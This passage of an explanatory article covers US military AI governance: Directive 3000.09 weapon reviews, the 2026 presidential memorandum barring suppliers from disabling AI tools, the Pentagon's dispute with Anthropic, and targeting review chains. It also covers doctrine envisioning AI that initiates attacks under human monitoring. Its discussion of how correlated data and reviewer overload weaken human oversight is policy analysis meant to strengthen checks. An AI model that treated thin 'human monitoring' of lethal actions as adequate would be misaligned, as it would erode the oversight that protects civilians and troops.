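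There is almost no public record of how the review has worked. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Like the low number of refusals by hospital committees, the absence of reviews is ambiguous. The review may have discouraged reckless proposals, or the military services may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions.

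### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 an executive order gave the Department of Defense a secondary name, the Department of War (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In January 2026 its head, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against it.

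Such limits let a supplier restrict a tool's use from outside the chain of command. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. The practical argument is that a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a tool during a battle. But if suppliers can't refuse particular uses, more depends on the government's own reviewers.

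The same memorandum required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and required the department to review it every year. The rules described above are from the January 2023 version, which he was told to update.

The memorandum also affects governance committees outside the weapons review. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework that required national security agencies to have AI governance boards. The new memorandum rescinds the 2024 one "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework and therefore the requirement. Agencies could still keep their boards, but an agency head can more easily close or ignore a board that isn't required.

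Boards may also return under another rule. The White House asked for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and wanted it to resemble the rules for other government systems where appropriate. Those rules, in the 2025 memorandum M-25-21, include AI governance boards. Congress has meanwhile required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee, according to LawAI, where senior officials will set policy for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced AI. Because this committee will write policy for future systems, it can't replace a board that decides whether a particular tool is ready.

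Further changes depend on Congress. The House and Senate have considered proposals on autonomous weapons in the defence bill for 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress had not enacted the bill. If it is still unfinished on 3 January 2027, it expires and Congress has to start again.

### How a target reaches a commander

Using an approved weapon against a particular building or person requires a separate decision. When there is time to plan, analysts identify a possible target and others check the identification. Lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful, specialists estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander decides. The table gives a simplified outline. The latest public version of the American procedures dates from 2018, and they have changed since then, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military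 Targets*, a Bloomberg report.

| Step | Main question | Where AI output could enter | Does it add an independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | What or who is this? | Searching images and messages for possible targets | It supplies the facts for later steps |
| Vetting | Is the identification right? | Summarising the evidence | Yes, if analysts return to the raw evidence or find more |
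| Legal review | Would an attack be lawful? | Preparing the file | It asks a new question, but often about the same facts |
| Civilian-harm review | Who else might be hurt? | Estimating who is nearby and what a weapon would damage | Yes, if staff look at the site again |
| Commander's decision | Should the attack go ahead? | Ranking targets and options | It adds authority, but not necessarily evidence |
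| Last look before firing | Has anything changed? | Recognising objects in live video | Yes, if the video is new and clear |

Reusing data is dangerous because each reviewer can do a good job and still approve a mistake. Suppose software uses old images to label a building a weapons store, but the building is now a clinic. The lawyer correctly advises that a weapons store can be a lawful target. The harm specialist estimates the likely casualties for a warehouse that is empty at night. The commander sees two favourable reviews, but neither reviewer checked whether the building was a weapons store.

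Because these errors are correlated, another reviewer who reads the same file would add little protection. The military could instead require someone to confirm each target using a source the AI did not use. This would resemble the two-person check on face matches, but with separate evidence as well as separate people. Commanders may not have enough time or surveillance aircraft to do this.

### The dispute over "human in the loop"

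In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine two months earlier without announcing it. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and Bloomberg's reporters had seen it. By their account, it describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

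Bloomberg described this as evidence of a focus on removing people from life-and-death decisions. The Pentagon replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that the revision was significant and included a new chapter on AI and more on reducing civilian harm.

Both sides therefore agree that the doctrine changed and that it now discusses AI. The quoted passages and the Pentagon's reply don't directly contradict each other, because the passages are about future systems and the reply is about present ones. Bloomberg interprets the doctrine as showing that the Pentagon intends to remove people from these decisions, but readers can't check this against the full text. The Pentagon's claim about current practice is equally hard to check.

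The revised doctrine came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether the doctrine reflected lessons from the Iran war. The timing doesn't show that AI helped select the school, and the announcement of an investigation doesn't establish what went wrong.

Even if the Pentagon's statement is accurate, it leaves out how carefully people examine the AI's output. A commander is in the loop whether they approve a recommendation after five seconds or spend an hour questioning the evidence. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes similar wording from allies, including "appropriate human oversight" in Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO. These phrases make people responsible but don't specify how long they should look or what evidence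 they should demand.

### The argument over speed

Defenders of layered review believe it prevents unlawful or mistaken attacks, including attacks on one's own side. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June about the risks of revising Directive 3000.09 quickly and shortening tests (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new version would stop autonomous or AI-enabled systems from killing American troops by mistake (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases in allied countries because of accidents. A slow review may therefore protect military power as well as civilians.

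The White House argues that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI while rivals moved ahead. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

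Delay can cost lives. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on defences against drones that tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

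Avoiding repeated reviews frees experts for new cases, but if the first reviewers miss a defect, every service that relies on their review will miss it too. The memo also requires reviewers to send a signed explanation for each refusal to a central task force. This discourages lazy refusals and creates a record that auditors could use. However, a hesitant reviewer may find it easier to approve a system than to write a refusal that superiors will examine. Requiring signed explanations for approvals too would remove this imbalance.

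The need for speed also differs between the two levels of review. A ten-day review of a weapon can happen long before a battle, but even a ten-minute review of a target may be too slow if the target is moving. A careful weapon review can leave fewer questions for the people reviewing targets, but they still have to check whether a particular building is now a clinic.

Other critics worry that reviewers approve too many cases to examine any of them properly. A panel that works ten hours a day, for example, would have an average of 30 minutes for each of 20 targets, three minutes for each of 200, or 36 seconds for each of 1,000. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the panel can do only 30 a day, and reviewing 200 targets a day would take seven such panels.

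Extra panels could accept different levels of civilian harm for similar targets, and they might all use the same flawed database. A single panel could instead concentrate on the 30 most doubtful targets. But if the AI chooses those 30, any mistake it makes with high confidence will probably be among the other 170, which nobody examines.

If a person must initiate each attack after a proper review, those 170 targets won't be attacked because there are too few reviewers, and some real threats may survive. If AI initiates attacks while people monitor it, all 170 could be attacked without proper review unless someone intervenes in time. A promise of "human monitoring" therefore means little without a limit on how many attacks each person monitors.

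The number of systems to review may also grow. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a command that would rapidly build up unmanned forces and reach its first level of readiness by October 2027. If the command proposes many autonomous weapons, the three senior officials, who also have other work, will have less time to review each one, as a targeting panel does when it has many targets to review.

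### What secrecy hides

The Pentagon has said it can't comment on how the review process applies to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders can read the questions that reviewers must ask, but not the minutes, refusals or disagreements, so they can't tell whether the three officials sent weapons back for more tests or approved every submission they received.

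Error rates are even harder to obtain for targeting. Investigators may find that a strike hit the wrong building, but calculating an error rate also requires the number of correct strikes. Measuring what the reviewers contributed requires information about the proposals they rejected, which nobody outside the process sees. In June the Department of War's *DTM 26-001* (2026) set rules for public communication about casualty assessments, but even complete casualty figures would describe only the attacks that went ahead.

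Some of this secrecy is necessary. If the Pentagon published its reasons for rejecting a weapon, an enemy could learn the weaknesses of similar weapons already in use. Publishing only the number of weapons reviewed, refused, exempted and waived each year would reveal much less, and an inspector general could check the totals against classified files. The audited totals would show whether the committee ever rejects a weapon, but not whether the rejections were justified.

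Military exercises could test how well reviewers catch errors in an AI's proposed targets. The Joint Staff says it already draws on exercises and wargames when it revises targeting doctrine. Organisers could plant hospitals and schools among the proposed targets, much as a police force could plant false face matches, then count how many each reviewer catches at 20 targets a day and at 200. The details could stay secret, but commanders would learn how many targets their reviewers can handle before they start to miss the planted sites.
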